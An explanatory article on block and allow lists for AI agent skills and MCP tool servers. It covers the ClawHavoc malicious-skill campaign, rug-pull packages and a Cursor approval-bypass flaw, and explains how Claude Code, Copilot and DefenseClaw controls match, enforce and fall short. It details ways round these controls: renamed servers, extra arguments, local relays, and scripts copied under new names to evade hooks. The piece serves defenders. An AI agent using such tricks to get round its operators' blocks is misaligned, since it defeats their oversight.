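# Block and allow lists for AI agent skills and tool servers: how a block takes away permissions and network access at runtime

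## What are agent skills and tool servers, and what does a block or allow list do?

Block and allow lists for AI agents determine which add-on components an agent may use. An agent is a language model that a program, called the agent client, runs in a loop. The model proposes an action, the client carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action. Agent clients include Anthropic's Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, and OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that appeared in November 2025. Users extend these clients with skills and tool servers, often written by people they do not know.

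### Skills and tool servers

A skill is a folder of instructions and other files that an agent can use for a task. Agent Skills' *Specification*, the common format, requires only one file, SKILL.md, which starts with a name and a description, followed by plain-prose instructions. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents and templates. According to Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), the client copies the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt, the standing text that precedes the user's request, at startup. If a description seems to fit the task, the model reads the full SKILL.md and can then open other files or run the scripts. The model can run a script without reading it, and therefore without checking what the code does.

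In OpenClaw, a skill has no separate permissions. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, found that skills run inside the agent's own process and can use whatever the agent can use, which usually means the file system, the shell, stored credentials and any account the agent is logged in to. One skill in Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026), named rankaj, posed as a weather tool, read the file where OpenClaw users keep their API keys (the passwords programs use to log in to online services) and sent the contents to an outside web address. The skill format includes an experimental field for the tools a skill may use, but this doesn't protect against a hostile author, because the skill's author fills it in and its purpose is to approve tools in advance.

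A tool server is a program that gives the agent functions to call through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic created. These functions typically search for, create or change records, according to Anthropic's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. A skill instead gives the agent instructions for doing a task.

A local tool server runs on the user's machine. The client starts it with a command from a configuration file and communicates with it through standard input and output. One sample configuration in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) documentation consists of the command npx, a package name and a folder path, which is enough to download a program from a public package registry and run it. MCP's *Security Best Practices* warns that such servers may have direct access to the user's system. Some clients offer one-click installation, and MCP's *MCP Client Security Requirements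 for Local Server* describes how these clients can run the embedded command without first showing it to the user.

A remote tool server runs elsewhere, and the client reaches it at a web address. It has no direct access to the user's disk, but it receives everything the agent sends to it and can do whatever the user has authorised in the service behind it, such as a mailbox or an accounting system. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) defines MCP as stateless, with every request complete in itself, so there is no lasting session to close, and cutting off one exchange does not prevent the next.

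### Block lists and allow lists

A block list, often called a "denylist" in product documents, names the components that may not run and allows all others. An allow list names the only components that may run. Security engineers call these approaches "default allow" and "default deny" because a component that nobody has assessed yet will run under a block list but not under an allow list.

Most components on a fast-growing registry are in that position. ClawHub, the public registry for OpenClaw, held 2,857 skills when Koi first audited it and more than 10,700 by 16 February 2026. A 20 April snapshot in *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) contains 66,157. A security team with a block list has to find the bad skills before its staff do. With an allow list, the team only has to examine the skills staff request, but staff have to wait and will request many different ones. *After the Party*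 (2026), a study of the same registry, found that the most popular tenth of skills accounted for 46.93% of downloads. An allow list of that tenth would have several thousand entries and still leave out more than half of what people download.

Block lists and allow lists can also work together, since an allow list may contain network destinations as well as components. In March 2026, Cisco announced DefenseClaw, an open-source tool for governing OpenClaw agents. It blocks a remote server by deleting the server's address from a list of permitted destinations.

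Blocking is still needed with an allow list, because a component can change after it is approved. Unit 42 describes a skill called money-radar, which gave advice on banks and brokerages. Each time it was used, it first fetched a list of products and referral links from the publisher's website. The publisher could change what the agent recommended by editing that list, without touching the installed skill. Anyone who had approved money-radar would have had to withdraw the approval later, possibly while an agent was using it.

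### The ClawHavoc campaign

Lists became urgent for OpenClaw users within days in late January and early February 2026, when attackers uploaded hundreds of skills to ClawHub that looked like cryptocurrency trackers, YouTube tools and software updaters. Koi, the security company that discovered the campaign, named it ClawHavoc. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that publishing a skill required only a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old, and that nobody checked who was behind the account.

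Most of the skills tricked users through a "Prerequisites" section in their documentation, which said the skill would not work until they installed a helper program. Windows users received a password-protected ZIP archive, which antivirus scanners could not look inside. Mac users received a command to paste into the terminal, which downloaded Atomic Stealer, commercial malware that steals saved passwords, browser data, SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets. The trick continued after the first wave. *MalSkillBench* (2026) found a fake prerequisite in 607 of the 703 malicious ClawHub skills it examined.

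Published figures for the size of the campaign differ, and some later accounts have mixed them up. Koi made the first count on 1 February. Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc*, from the response team of a Chinese antivirus company, followed four days later. Bitdefender's *Technical Advisory* is undated, but it gives the registry's size as about 5,000 skills, which dates it between Koi's two counts.

| Date (2026) | Source | Malicious skills | What the figure covers |
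|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Koi | 341 of 2,857 (12%) | All skills then on ClawHub; 335 belonged to ClawHavoc |
| 5 February | Antiy CERT | 1,184 | Packages that had ever appeared on ClawHub, from 12 accounts |
| February | Bitdefender | Almost 900 (nearly 20%) | All campaigns; ClawHavoc accounted for 300 or more |
| 16 February | Koi | 824 of over 10,700 (8%) | All malicious skills found up to then |
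| March | Cisco | Over 800 (roughly 20%) | Attributed entirely to ClawHavoc |
| 20 April | *From Instructions to Exploits* | 627 of 66,157 (1%) | Skills confirmed as malicious by testing and manual review |

Antiy CERT's count of 1,184 is eleven days older than Koi's 824, and it is higher at least partly because it includes packages that ClawHub had already taken down. Cisco's "over 800" would fit either Koi's count or Bitdefender's, but its 20 percent share fits only Bitdefender's, which suggests that Cisco took the figure from Bitdefender. If so, Cisco's post attributes to ClawHavoc what Bitdefender had found across several campaigns. *SkillGate* (2026) gives 1,184 packages as roughly 20 percent of listed skills, but the total and the percentage appear to come from different counts. The counts also used different methods, which may account for some of the fall to 1 percent in April. Even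 so, "one skill in five" describes, at most, a short period in February.

ClawHub removed most of the skills over a period of months. Of the 627 that *From Instructions to Exploits* confirmed in April, only 23 were still identifiable in the registry by 15 July. But removing a skill from a registry does not delete the copies people have already installed, and the removals were not immediate. On 5 February Antiy CERT found 60 packages from a single account still online, with 14,285 downloads between them, and compiled their addresses so that network administrators could block them. Koi published Clawdex, a skill that checks other skills against a database of known malicious ones, both before and after installation. The agent can consult Clawdex, but Koi describes no mechanism that forces it to do so or stops an installation if it does not.

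### Where a block can act

Clawdex is therefore an advisory control, which warns about an action but doesn't stop it. Under hard enforcement, the system prevents the action, and neither the user nor the model can override it. A block can act in five places.

1. At installation, a registry or an installer can refuse to deliver the component, as ClawHub now does with skills that its scanners flag as malicious.
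2. At loading, the agent client can leave a skill out of the system prompt, or decline to start or contact a tool server.
3. At the individual tool call, a check between the model and the tool can refuse the request and return an error.
4. At the sandbox, a confined environment that limits the files, system calls and network destinations of a process, and at its egress proxy, the program through which all outgoing connections must pass, the system can deny a component its access even if the client has let it run.
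5. At the issuer of credentials, the service that gave out a key or an access token can withdraw it, so that requests with that credential fail wherever they come from.

Which of these matter depends on what stage the component has reached. For example, a company's accounts department uses an agent to process supplier invoices. The agent has a skill called "invoice-helper", made up of instructions and a script that reads amounts and account numbers from PDF files. It also uses a remote tool server at mcp.example.com, for which it holds an access token, and a local tool server that the client launched with a command at the start of the working day. While the agent is processing a batch of invoices, the security team receives a warning about all three and decides to block them at once.

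Refusing installation does not help, because all three are already in place. The model may have already read the instructions of invoice-helper, and the script may be running now. The local server is running with the permissions of the user who started the client. The token for mcp.example.com is valid, and any program with a copy can use it.

DefenseClaw is meant for this situation. SiliconANGLE's *Cisco debuts new AI agent security features, open-source DefenseClaw tool* (2026) reported that Cisco presented it on 23 March 2026 as a layer on top of OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents. According to Cisco's launch post, enforcement of its block and allow lists is "not advisory", and a block on a skill or a server takes effect in under two seconds, without a restart. This is a vendor's description of its own product, published a few days before the code was due on GitHub on 27 March, but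 it does provide a standard for judging any system of this kind. What must happen, and in which of the five places, for the claim to be true of the skill, the remote server and the local server in the accounts department?

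## How does a list recognise the skill or server it names?

To block the three components in the accounts department, the security team has to list an identifier for each one, and the agent client has to find the same identifier in whatever it is about to load. If somebody alters a blocked component's identifier, the entry no longer matches and the component runs. If an approved component's identifier changes for an innocent reason, staff lose a tool that was working.

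### What an entry can match

The simplest identifier is a display name. For a tool server, this is the label a user types when adding the server to the client. For a skill, it is the name the author gives in SKILL.md. A registry ID is the name a publisher uses to list a component in a catalogue, such as the public MCP registry. An entry can also match a remote server's web address, or a local server's start command with its arguments.

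Two more identifiers come from cryptography. A content hash is a short string calculated from a file's bytes. Changing a single byte produces a different hash, and nobody has a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A signature ties a file to its publisher. The publisher signs the file with a private key, and the client checks the signature with the matching public key.

| Identifier | Change that lets a blocked component run | Harmless change that shuts out an approved one | What can change while an allow entry still matches |
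|---|---|---|---|
| Display name | A new label | A new label | Command, address and code |
| Registry ID | Publication under a second ID | The publisher renames the listing | Code, host and tool descriptions |
| Web address | A second address for the same server, or a local program that relays requests to it | A move to a new host | Everything the server does |
| Start command | One extra argument | One extra argument | The package or file that the command runs |
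| Content hash | One changed byte | Any update, including a security fix | Nothing in the hashed files, but anything they fetch while running |
| Publisher's signature | A new key, or no signature | The publisher replaces a key | Anything the same publisher signs |

An identifier that works well on one kind of list can work badly on the other. A hash is a poor basis for a block list, because the author of a malicious skill can add a space to SKILL.md, which changes the hash, and publish it again. That sensitivity is useful on an allow list, because an altered copy does not match and so does not load. A web address entry should cover every path on the host if it is on a block list, but only what staff need if it is on an allow list.

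### Claude Code's rules

Anthropic's *Control MCP server access for your organization* describes an allow list for tool servers, called allowedMcpServers, and a block list, called deniedMcpServers. Administrators can use three types of entry in either list. A serverUrl entry matches the address of a remote server and can contain the wildcard *, which matches any sequence of characters. A serverCommand entry matches the command that starts a local server. A serverName entry matches the label of either kind of server.

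Claude Code makes three checks before it loads a server:

1. It merges the lists. Entries from the organisation's settings, the user's settings and the project's settings go into one allow list and one block list. An administrator can make Claude Code ignore every allow list except the organisation's own, but the block lists always merge.
2. It compares the server with the block list. If the address, command or name matches any entry, Claude Code refuses to load the server, and no allow entry can reverse this.
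3. It compares the server with the allow list, if there is one, and loads the server only if it finds a match.

A block entry always overrides an allow entry, so adding one can only remove servers. Anthropic can therefore let users add their own block entries without weakening the organisation's policy. Users can also approve extra servers for themselves by adding allow entries, unless the administrator has restricted the allow list to the organisation's settings.

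A missing allow list and an empty one also have opposite effects. If no settings file contains allowedMcpServers, every server that passed the block list loads. If the setting is present but has no entries, the only servers that load are those the organisation provides and a few built-in ones. An administrator who tries to withdraw the last approved server by deleting the whole setting, instead of just the last entry, therefore allows every server that is not on the block list. A block list blocks nothing whether it is missing or empty.

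Anthropic warns that a name entry, in either list, "is not a security control", because a user can call any server "github". Claude Code partly compensates for this on the allow list. It ignores name entries for remote servers if the list contains any serverUrl entry, and for local servers if it contains any serverCommand entry. Because each rule covers only one type of server, a name entry can still admit the other type. In one of Anthropic's examples, the allow list contains the name "github" and one approved command. Claude Code refuses a local server called "github" because its command is not on the list, but loads a remote server called "github" from any address.

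The block list always applies entries that identify a server by name, but renaming the server gets around them. These entries can also stop matching by accident. For example, Anthropic lets administrators block connectors from its claude.ai service by display name, such as "claude.ai Slack", but that name can change, or gain a number when two connectors share it.

A command matches an entry only if its arguments are the same and in the same order, so an entry for "npx -y server" does not cover "npx server". Address matching is more flexible, because Claude Code ignores case in the host name and a pattern without a path covers every path on the host. The scheme must still match, so a pattern has to begin with *:// to cover both http and https.

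Entries can also contain variables, such as ${HOME} for the user's home folder, which Claude Code replaces with their values before matching. Someone who can change a variable could therefore change what an entry means. Claude Code takes the values for policy entries from the environment in which it started and from the organisation's settings, so a project's settings file cannot redefine an allow entry. If a variable would change the host in an allow entry, Claude Code ignores that entry, but a block entry like this still applies. Anthropic recommends writing out addresses and commands in full, because the shell that launches Claude Code can still supply a different value.

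Built-in servers and most servers that the organisation provides do not need an allow entry, but the block list still applies to them. Servers that run inside the program that started the session skip all three checks, including the block list.

### The rules applied to the accounts department

Suppose that the client starts the department's local server with the command "npx -y ledger-server". The department already has an allow list, and after the warning the security team adds a block list:

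```json
{
  "allowManagedMcpServersOnly": true,
  "allowedMcpServers": [
    { "serverUrl": "https://*.example.com/*" },
    { "serverCommand": ["npx", "-y", "ledger-server"] }
  ],
  "deniedMcpServers": [
    { "serverUrl": "*://mcp.example.com/*" },
    { "serverCommand": ["npx", "-y", "ledger-server"] },
    { "serverName": "invoice-helper" }
  ]
}
```

The remote server at mcp.example.com matches both lists, so Claude Code refuses to load it. Other servers on example.com still load. The block entry is needed to make this exception to a wildcard that the department wants to keep. A user could try to get around the block with a local program that relays requests to mcp.example.com. Claude Code would treat the relay as a local server and would not compare it with the address entries. It would still refuse to load the relay under this configuration, because the relay's command is not on the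 allow list, but it would load the relay if the team had deployed only the block list.

The local server also matches both lists, and Claude Code refuses it. If a user adds "--quiet" to the end of the command, it no longer matches either entry, and the server still does not load because the new command is not on the allow list. Without an allow list, the extra argument would let the server load. Blocking by command therefore does little to stop anyone who can edit the configuration, unless there is also an allow list.

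The team could instead have deleted the local server's allow entry, with the same result in this configuration. However, that is the only serverCommand entry on the allow list, and removing it would make name entries apply to local servers again. If a colleague later added an allow entry for the name "github", any local program with that name could run.

The entry for invoice-helper has no effect on the skill, because both lists apply only to tool servers. It would block only a server labelled "invoice-helper". To block the skill, the team needs a control that covers skills.

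### How GitHub Copilot differs

GitHub adopted the same three entry types for Copilot in August 2026. Its *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* describes name matching as a convenience and not a security control, as Anthropic does. *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments*, the guide for Microsoft's code editor VS Code, explains that whoever writes the configuration supplies the name, so the name doesn't verify the command, address or publisher. GitHub's *MCP server usage in your company* recommends the three entry types over an older method that matches only names or registry IDs and that users can bypass by editing a configuration file.

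Claude Code and Copilot combine allow lists differently. Suppose one settings source allows servers A and B, and another allows B and C. Claude Code allows all three unless an administrator has restricted it to the organisation's list. Copilot allows only B, because a server has to appear on every allow list. Both products merge their block lists and let a block override any approval, but administrators cannot use Copilot's lists to block GitHub's own servers.

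GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings* also explains how Copilot standardises web addresses before comparing them. The same host can be written in several ways, so a blocked server could otherwise avoid a match. For example, "%65vil" and "evil" are the same host name because "%65" encodes the letter e. Copilot decodes encoded characters, converts the host to lower case, removes default port numbers and converts international characters to a standard form. It also prevents a wildcard in the host name from matching past the next slash. Otherwise the allow pattern `https://*.example.com/*` would match `https://attacker.test/x.example.com/`, where the approved name is only part of the path on somebody else's server.

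Copilot lets administrators control skills by plugin, a package that can contain both skills and tool servers. They can switch off a plugin by its name and its marketplace's name, and they can restrict installation to approved marketplaces. If invoice-helper had come in a marketplace plugin, the team could block it with an entry for that plugin, but the entry would not match a copy of the skill that an employee had saved in a folder by hand.

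### Approved entries whose contents change

GitHub's sample configuration allows the command "npx @playwright/mcp@latest". The word "latest" makes npx fetch the publisher's most recent release. The rules require an exact match, and the command will keep matching the entry even if the publisher changes what is in the package.

Security researchers use the term "rug pull" for a component that turns harmful after people have come to trust it. According to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, an attacker can do this by replacing a tool's description, changing its code, redirecting its address or compromising a package it depends on. *MCP-38* also reports that current clients do not alert users when a tool's definition changes.

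*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026 and compared successive versions of the 8,900 that had more than one. Of these 8,900, 40.6% had changed silently, meaning that their description or destination changed while their identifiers stayed the same. Most of these changes were rewritten descriptions, which affected 36.4% of the 8,900 and are usually harmless. More worryingly, 370 servers (4.2%) had moved their remote address to a different host while keeping their registry identity. Kraishan expects that most of these moves were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor the client can distinguish a migration from a takeover.

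How a list treats those 370 servers depends on which identifier it uses. An allow entry for the registry ID would accept the new host without flagging the change, while an entry for the old address would reject it, and staff would lose the server until somebody approved the move. The registry does not record tool definitions, so Kraishan could not measure how often the tools had changed. Among servers that did change, the median time to the first change was zero days, so a review done at installation would soon be out of date.

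Two cases from 2025 show how a trusted identifier can lead to harmful code. The first is postmark-mcp, a package on npm, the public registry for JavaScript software, that let agents send email through the Postmark service. Koi found that its developer had copied the code from Postmark's official GitHub repository and published it under the same name. Fifteen versions worked as advertised, but version 1.0.16 added a line that sent a blind copy of every email to an address at giftshop.club. *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*, from Thailand's computer emergency response team (ThaiCERT), dates that version to 17 September 2025.

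Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were using the package, based on 1,500 downloads a week and assuming that a fifth of them were in active use. This is probably too high. ThaiCERT reports about 1,643 downloads in total before the package disappeared from npm, little more than one week's downloads at Koi's rate. Koi also counted every download as a separate organisation.

An allow entry for the name "postmark-mcp" or the command "npx -y postmark-mcp" would have matched both the harmless and the harmful versions. A signature check could have helped, depending on whose key the client trusted. The same person published all the versions, so his signature would have been equally valid on the harmful version 1.0.16. But Postmark stated that it had not published its MCP server on npm before the incident, so a client that accepted only packages signed by Postmark would have rejected this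 one from the start.

The second case is CVE-2025-54136, the tracking number for a flaw in Cursor, an AI code editor. Cursor reads a project's tool servers from a configuration file inside the project and asks the user to approve each new one. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, found that Cursor tied this approval to the server's name alone. In their demonstration, an attacker adds a server with a harmless command, such as one that prints some text, to a shared project and waits for a colleague to approve it. The attacker then replaces the command but keeps the name. From then on, Cursor runs the new command without asking every time the colleague opens the project. In the demonstration, this command gave the attacker remote control of the colleague's machine.

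Check Point, the security company where Charikov and colleagues work, reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released a corrected version on 29 July. The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025) gives its severity as 7.2 out of 10. The corrected version asks again after any change to the configuration entry, even an added space.

That correction would not have stopped the harmful version of postmark-mcp. Cursor now detects changes to the command, but the same command downloaded both the harmless versions and the harmful one. To detect that difference, a client has to check what the command downloads.

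### Pinning and signing

Pinning means recording a component's hash when somebody approves it and checking the hash each time the component loads. If the hash has changed, the client refuses to load the component or asks for a new approval. Kraishan recommends that clients pin components without waiting for the registry to improve. On first use, the client would record the host of a remote server or the hash of a package, then tell the user if it later changed.

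An administrator can point to a Copilot plugin marketplace by a branch, a tag or a commit hash in its code repository. The repository's owner can move a branch or a tag to different content, but a commit hash always refers to the same content. For an npm package named in an exact command, the nearest equivalent to a commit hash is a version number, as in "postmark-mcp@1.0.15". Using a version number relies on npm keeping published versions unchanged, and it does not fix the versions of the other packages that postmark-mcp downloads.

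A hash covers only the content it was calculated from. The skill money-radar, for example, would have kept the same hash while its publisher changed the list it fetched. Remote servers are harder still, because their code is on somebody else's machine. The client can hash the tool definitions the server sends (names, descriptions and input formats), but not the program that answers the calls.

*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes adding signed and versioned tool definitions to MCP. The provider signs each definition, which lists the permissions the tool needs. The client verifies the signature and looks for an earlier approval of the tool. If there is none, or if the version is newer, it asks the user to approve the definition. If the version is the same, the client compares the definition's hash with the stored one and asks for approval if they differ. It then saves the new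 version, hash and permissions.

This scheme alerts the user if an attacker alters an approved definition. But the user can still approve the change, even when the version number is unchanged and the proposal's own code logs the mismatch as tampering. The scheme is weaker against changes in behaviour. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a wallpaper tool whose provider secretly makes it search the user's documents for financial information. They suggest including a hash of the tool's technical interface in the definition, so that a change to the interface requires a new version. But a provider could add the search without changing the definition or the interface. The hashes would still match, and only a restriction on the tool's access to files would stop the search.

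A signature also doesn't show what a skill or server does when it runs. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) says that a signature "proves only who published the exact bytes". A client that pins a publisher's key accepts every later release with a valid signature from that key.

Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that providers have to manage signing keys, clients have to build the checks, and the scheme protects few people until both sides adopt it. Checking tokens and consulting a remote policy service would also delay tool calls. For an organisation that pins its components, though, approving updates is likely to take the most ongoing work.

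In Kraishan's data, the 8,900 servers with more than one version went through 37,160 version changes in at most eleven months, an average of about four each. A company that pinned 25 such servers would face around 100 approvals in that time. A few publishers who release several versions a day inflate this average somewhat, but the average also leaves out skills and the packages that servers depend on.

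An approval protects a company only if the review behind it catches harmful changes. A company that had pinned postmark-mcp from the beginning would have approved more than a dozen harmless updates before version 1.0.16. The reviewer would then have had to notice the one new line, on line 231 of the code. The company could have avoided the reviews by staying on an old version, but it would have missed any security fixes in newer ones.

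## What happens inside the agent when a skill is blocked?

When Cisco launched DefenseClaw, it claimed that blocking a skill removes its sandbox permissions, quarantines its files, and gives the agent an error if it tries to use the skill. In the accounts department's case, one command would do all this to invoice-helper while the agent is still working through its batch of invoices.

Cisco's command reference, *defenseclaw skill*, describes a narrower kind of block. Block, disable and quarantine are separate commands, and Cisco warns that the block command does "not affect already-running skills".

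### Block, disable and quarantine

The block command adds a skill's name to a list, and DefenseClaw's installer then rejects any skill with that name before scanning it. DefenseClaw also has a background service, which Cisco calls the gateway or the sidecar, that watches the folders where skills are kept. When a new skill appears there, the service checks it against the block list first, according to Cisco's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The service can therefore detect a blocked skill that an employee copies into the folder by hand. But it responds to changes in the folder, and blocking invoice-helper, which is already there, does not change its files, so the team should not count on the service to act.

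The disable command sends OpenClaw a message that stops a running agent from using the skill's tools until somebody enables the skill again. The skill's files stay in place, and a user can still install another copy. Cisco's *Features* adds that the command works only while DefenseClaw's background service is running.

The quarantine command moves the skill's folder to a holding area, from which an administrator can restore it.

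| Command | Stops a new installation | Affects a running agent | Removes the files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Yes, by name | No | No |
| Disable | No | Stops use of the skill's tools | No |
| Quarantine | No | Stops anything that has to open the files again | Yes, from their original folder |

To get all three effects, the security team has to run all three commands:

```
defenseclaw skill disable invoice-helper
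defenseclaw skill quarantine invoice-helper
defenseclaw skill block invoice-helper --reason "security warning"
```

DefenseClaw can also combine these actions automatically after a scan. Under the sample policy in Cisco's *Setup skill scanner*, it quarantines a skill, disables it and blocks its installation if the scan finds a problem of high or critical severity. An administrator can set each action separately, so another policy might disable a skill and leave its files alone. Cisco's launch claim fits this automatic response better than it fits the block command. In the accounts department, however, the warning came from outside and no scan has flagged invoice-helper, so DefenseClaw does not respond automatically.

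Cisco's FAQ repeats the broader claim that a block on a skill takes effect immediately. This agrees with the command reference only if "blocking" in the FAQ also includes disabling or quarantining. The command reference is the safer guide because it describes each command individually. A team can check it by blocking a harmless skill while an agent is using it.

The unblock command clears the records of all three actions but leaves the files in quarantine. Cisco tells administrators to unblock the skill before restoring the files. Otherwise, the background service could find a blocked skill in the folder and quarantine it again.

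### What quarantine does to the files

DefenseClaw quarantines a skill by copying its folder and then deleting the original. According to Cisco's *Enforcement*, if the copy succeeds but the deletion fails, the software returns an error with the copy's location. Some or all of the original then remains where the agent can find it. The deletion could fail if DefenseClaw lacks permission to delete a file. The team should therefore check that the original folder is gone.

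There may also be other copies of the skill. OpenClaw normally installs a skill in the workspace the agent is using, but a user can install it in a folder shared by every agent on the machine. Claude Code, Cursor and Codex each have their own skills folder. Cisco describes quarantine as moving "the skill's directory", so a team that knows of one copy of invoice-helper should search for others before considering the skill gone.

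By default, the quarantine area is inside the .defenseclaw folder in a user's home folder. Moving files there prevents the agent from finding them in the usual place, but if the agent runs under the same user account, it can still open them by their new path. Only a different owner or stricter file permissions would prevent it from reading them.

### What counts as using a skill

Cisco's promise of an error is easy to understand for a tool server, because the client can refuse a call to a named function, but a skill such as invoice-helper has no named functions. According to *Skills*, a page of Bionic GPT course material, the model in OpenClaw finds the location of SKILL.md in its prompt and opens the file with its usual file-reading tool. It then follows the instructions using general tools for editing files and running commands.

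The agent therefore uses invoice-helper through two ordinary tool calls. It reads SKILL.md and later runs a command such as "python skills/invoice-helper/extract.py batch-07.pdf". After quarantine, both calls fail because the files are no longer at those paths. The model gets an error, as Cisco promised, but it is the same error that any missing file would produce.

Disabling invoice-helper does less. Cisco says that disabling a skill stops the agent from using the skill's tools, but invoice-helper has only instructions and a script. Both stay on disk, and their location may already be in the model's prompt. Unless another control prevents it, the agent can still open SKILL.md with its general reading tool, so a team that only disables invoice-helper is relying on the model not to do so.

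### The check before each tool call

DefenseClaw does have a control that can intervene at this point. It installs a plugin inside OpenClaw, which uses a hook, a place in OpenClaw's code where other software can step in before an action. Cisco's *OpenClaw* describes the sequence:

1. The model proposes a tool call, and OpenClaw passes it to the plugin before running it.
2. The plugin sends the tool's name and arguments to DefenseClaw's background service.
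3. The service checks them against its rules and replies that the call may go ahead, must stop, or must wait for a person's approval.
4. The plugin lets OpenClaw run the call or returns a refusal.

Cisco keeps all security decisions in the background service, not the plugin, so that there is one place to update when a policy changes.

The README for Cisco's *DefenseClaw* lists six categories of rules for these checks: passwords and keys in the arguments, dangerous shell commands, sensitive files, addresses associated with attacks, changes to the agent's memory or instructions, and text that resembles prompt injection (hidden instructions meant to redirect the model). When the agent writes or edits a file, the service also scans the new content for risky code.

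These rules are based on the content of a call. None of the six categories covers whether the call came from a blocked skill, and this may not be clear from the call itself. In the command above, the only trace of invoice-helper is the folder name in the path, which would disappear if the model copied the same code into a file called totals.py and ran that file instead.

The hook is also limited to what passes through the agent's tools. When the agent runs extract.py, the hook can examine the command that starts the script, but not the files the script then opens or the connections it makes, because those requests go directly to the operating system. A malicious script with an innocent name could pass the check and then read the department's bank details.

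Administrators can also block individual tools. Cisco's *defenseclaw tool* describes a setting that limits such a block to one skill or tool server, which is useful if a skill exposes a named tool. But for invoice-helper, the team would have to block the general tool for running commands, which would stop most of the agent's other work. Cisco also says that blocked tools are "flagged" when the agent calls them, which is a weaker claim than saying the calls are cancelled.

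By default, DefenseClaw runs in observe mode, which logs dangerous calls but lets them proceed. An administrator has to switch to action mode before high and critical findings block a call, as Cisco's *Overview* explains. Even then, the hook allows a call by default if the check itself fails. The check also runs only when OpenClaw calls the hook, and before version 2026.5.6 some skill commands could run without the hook, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-53845* (2026).

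### Why there may be no permission to revoke

A system can only take permissions away from a skill if it gave the skill some to begin with. Cisco's *Setup sandbox* explains that in DefenseClaw's sandbox mode, all of OpenClaw runs under one restricted user account called "sandbox". NVIDIA likewise describes an OpenShell sandbox as holding an agent's workload, including any code the agent generates and any processes it starts. The restrictions apply to the agent and everything it runs, and the skill invoice-helper has no account or file rules of its own.

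Suppose the sandbox allows access to the invoices folder because invoice-helper needs it. The agent and all its other skills have the same access. If the team removed the folder from the rules, invoice-helper could no longer read invoices, but the approved skill that files them would also stop working. The sandbox has no setting that blocks the folder only when the agent is following invoice-helper.

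Credentials can have the same problem. When a user configures an API key for one OpenClaw skill, OpenClaw adds it to its own environment variables for the duration of the agent's run. Programs normally inherit these variables from whatever starts them, so another skill's scripts may be able to read the key.

Blocking a remote tool server changes the sandbox's network rules, but for a blocked skill Cisco describes only moving its files, disabling its use and refusing installation. The commands therefore don't clearly support the launch claim that a blocked skill loses its "sandbox permissions". Once its files are gone, the skill can no longer use the agent's permissions, but the agent still has them, and so does any script that is already running.

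### What is missing on macOS and Windows

DefenseClaw's sandbox mode works only on Linux. For Macs and Windows machines, Cisco's *Sandbox overview* recommends host mode, in which OpenClaw runs directly on the computer. Cisco's *macOS fallback* confirms that scanning, checks on prompts and tool calls, and the audit log still work on a Mac. Block lists also work, and quarantine needs only the ability to move files.

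Host mode lacks the controls that a sandbox places on a running script. In a Linux sandbox, extract.py can open only the files that the sandbox policy permits, and the sandbox's network rules limit its connections. On a Mac, the same script normally has the access of the employee who started OpenClaw. It could read saved browser data or SSH keys in that person's home folder, even if these have nothing to do with invoices. DefenseClaw's hook could have stopped the script only when the agent issued the command.

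Many Linux users are in the same position. Cisco advises against sandbox mode on a developer's workstation and recommends it for a server that runs OpenClaw for many users, or for a shared machine that builds and tests software. Setting up sandbox mode also requires administrator rights. An employee who runs OpenClaw on a laptop is therefore probably using host mode, whatever the operating system.

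An organisation could move the accounts department's agent to a Linux server to get the sandbox. This would restrict what extract.py can reach, but would not give the skill separate permissions. It could also put many employees' work inside one sandbox, which would make a complete shutdown more disruptive.

### Giving each skill its own permissions

Another design assigns permissions to each component from the start. VentureBeat's *OpenClaw can bypass your EDR, DLP and IAM* describes IronClaw, NEAR AI's rewrite of OpenClaw, which runs each untrusted tool in a WebAssembly sandbox. WebAssembly is a program format whose code can reach files or the network only through functions provided by the program running it, called the host. A tool starts with no permissions and has to request access to the network, files or an outside service. The host adds credentials to requests as they leave, so the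 tool never holds a password it could copy.

If extract.py ran this way, the host could grant it read access to one invoices folder and nothing else, and a block would revoke that access. The host would refuse the script's next request for a file, and the agent's other tools would continue as before. The script would still have any invoice data it had already read, but no network connection to send it out.

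This approach requires somebody to decide what each tool needs, and a script that expects an ordinary operating system may not work in WebAssembly without changes. If users approve every request for the whole home folder, they bring back the original problem, because every tool then has the same access in practice. VentureBeat describes IronClaw's architecture, which isn't enough to show how much the isolation slows an agent or how many attacks it stops.

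It also leaves out the part of a skill that is only text. The host can confine extract.py because it is a program that makes specific requests, which the host can refuse. The model follows the instructions in SKILL.md using whatever tools the agent has. To restrict those instructions separately, a client would have to identify which of the model's actions they caused, but a model that has read three skills and a user's request may combine all four in a single command.

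OpenShell partly supports separate grants for network access. Its rules can allow a destination for one program only, such as github.com for Git. According to *NemoClaw Security Best Practices*, the security guide for NVIDIA's package for running OpenClaw in OpenShell, the system identifies the program by using the kernel to find which executable file the process is running. It also checks the programs that started the process and calculates a hash of each one. If somebody replaces the file while the sandbox is running, the hash no longer matches and OpenShell refuses the connection.

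This works well for a skill with its own compiled program. But the executable for extract.py is the Python interpreter, so a rule that lets Python reach the bank's website also lets other skills' Python scripts reach the site, unless a different chain of programs started them.

An organisation that uses OpenClaw can get closer to separate permissions for each skill by dividing the work between agents. It could run one agent for reading invoices, with its own sandbox and only the skills it needs, and another for correspondence. The security team could then shut down the invoice agent without affecting the other. This separation is coarser than per-skill permissions, and the agents have to pass work to each other, but current software already supports it.

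### What Linux can take back from a running process

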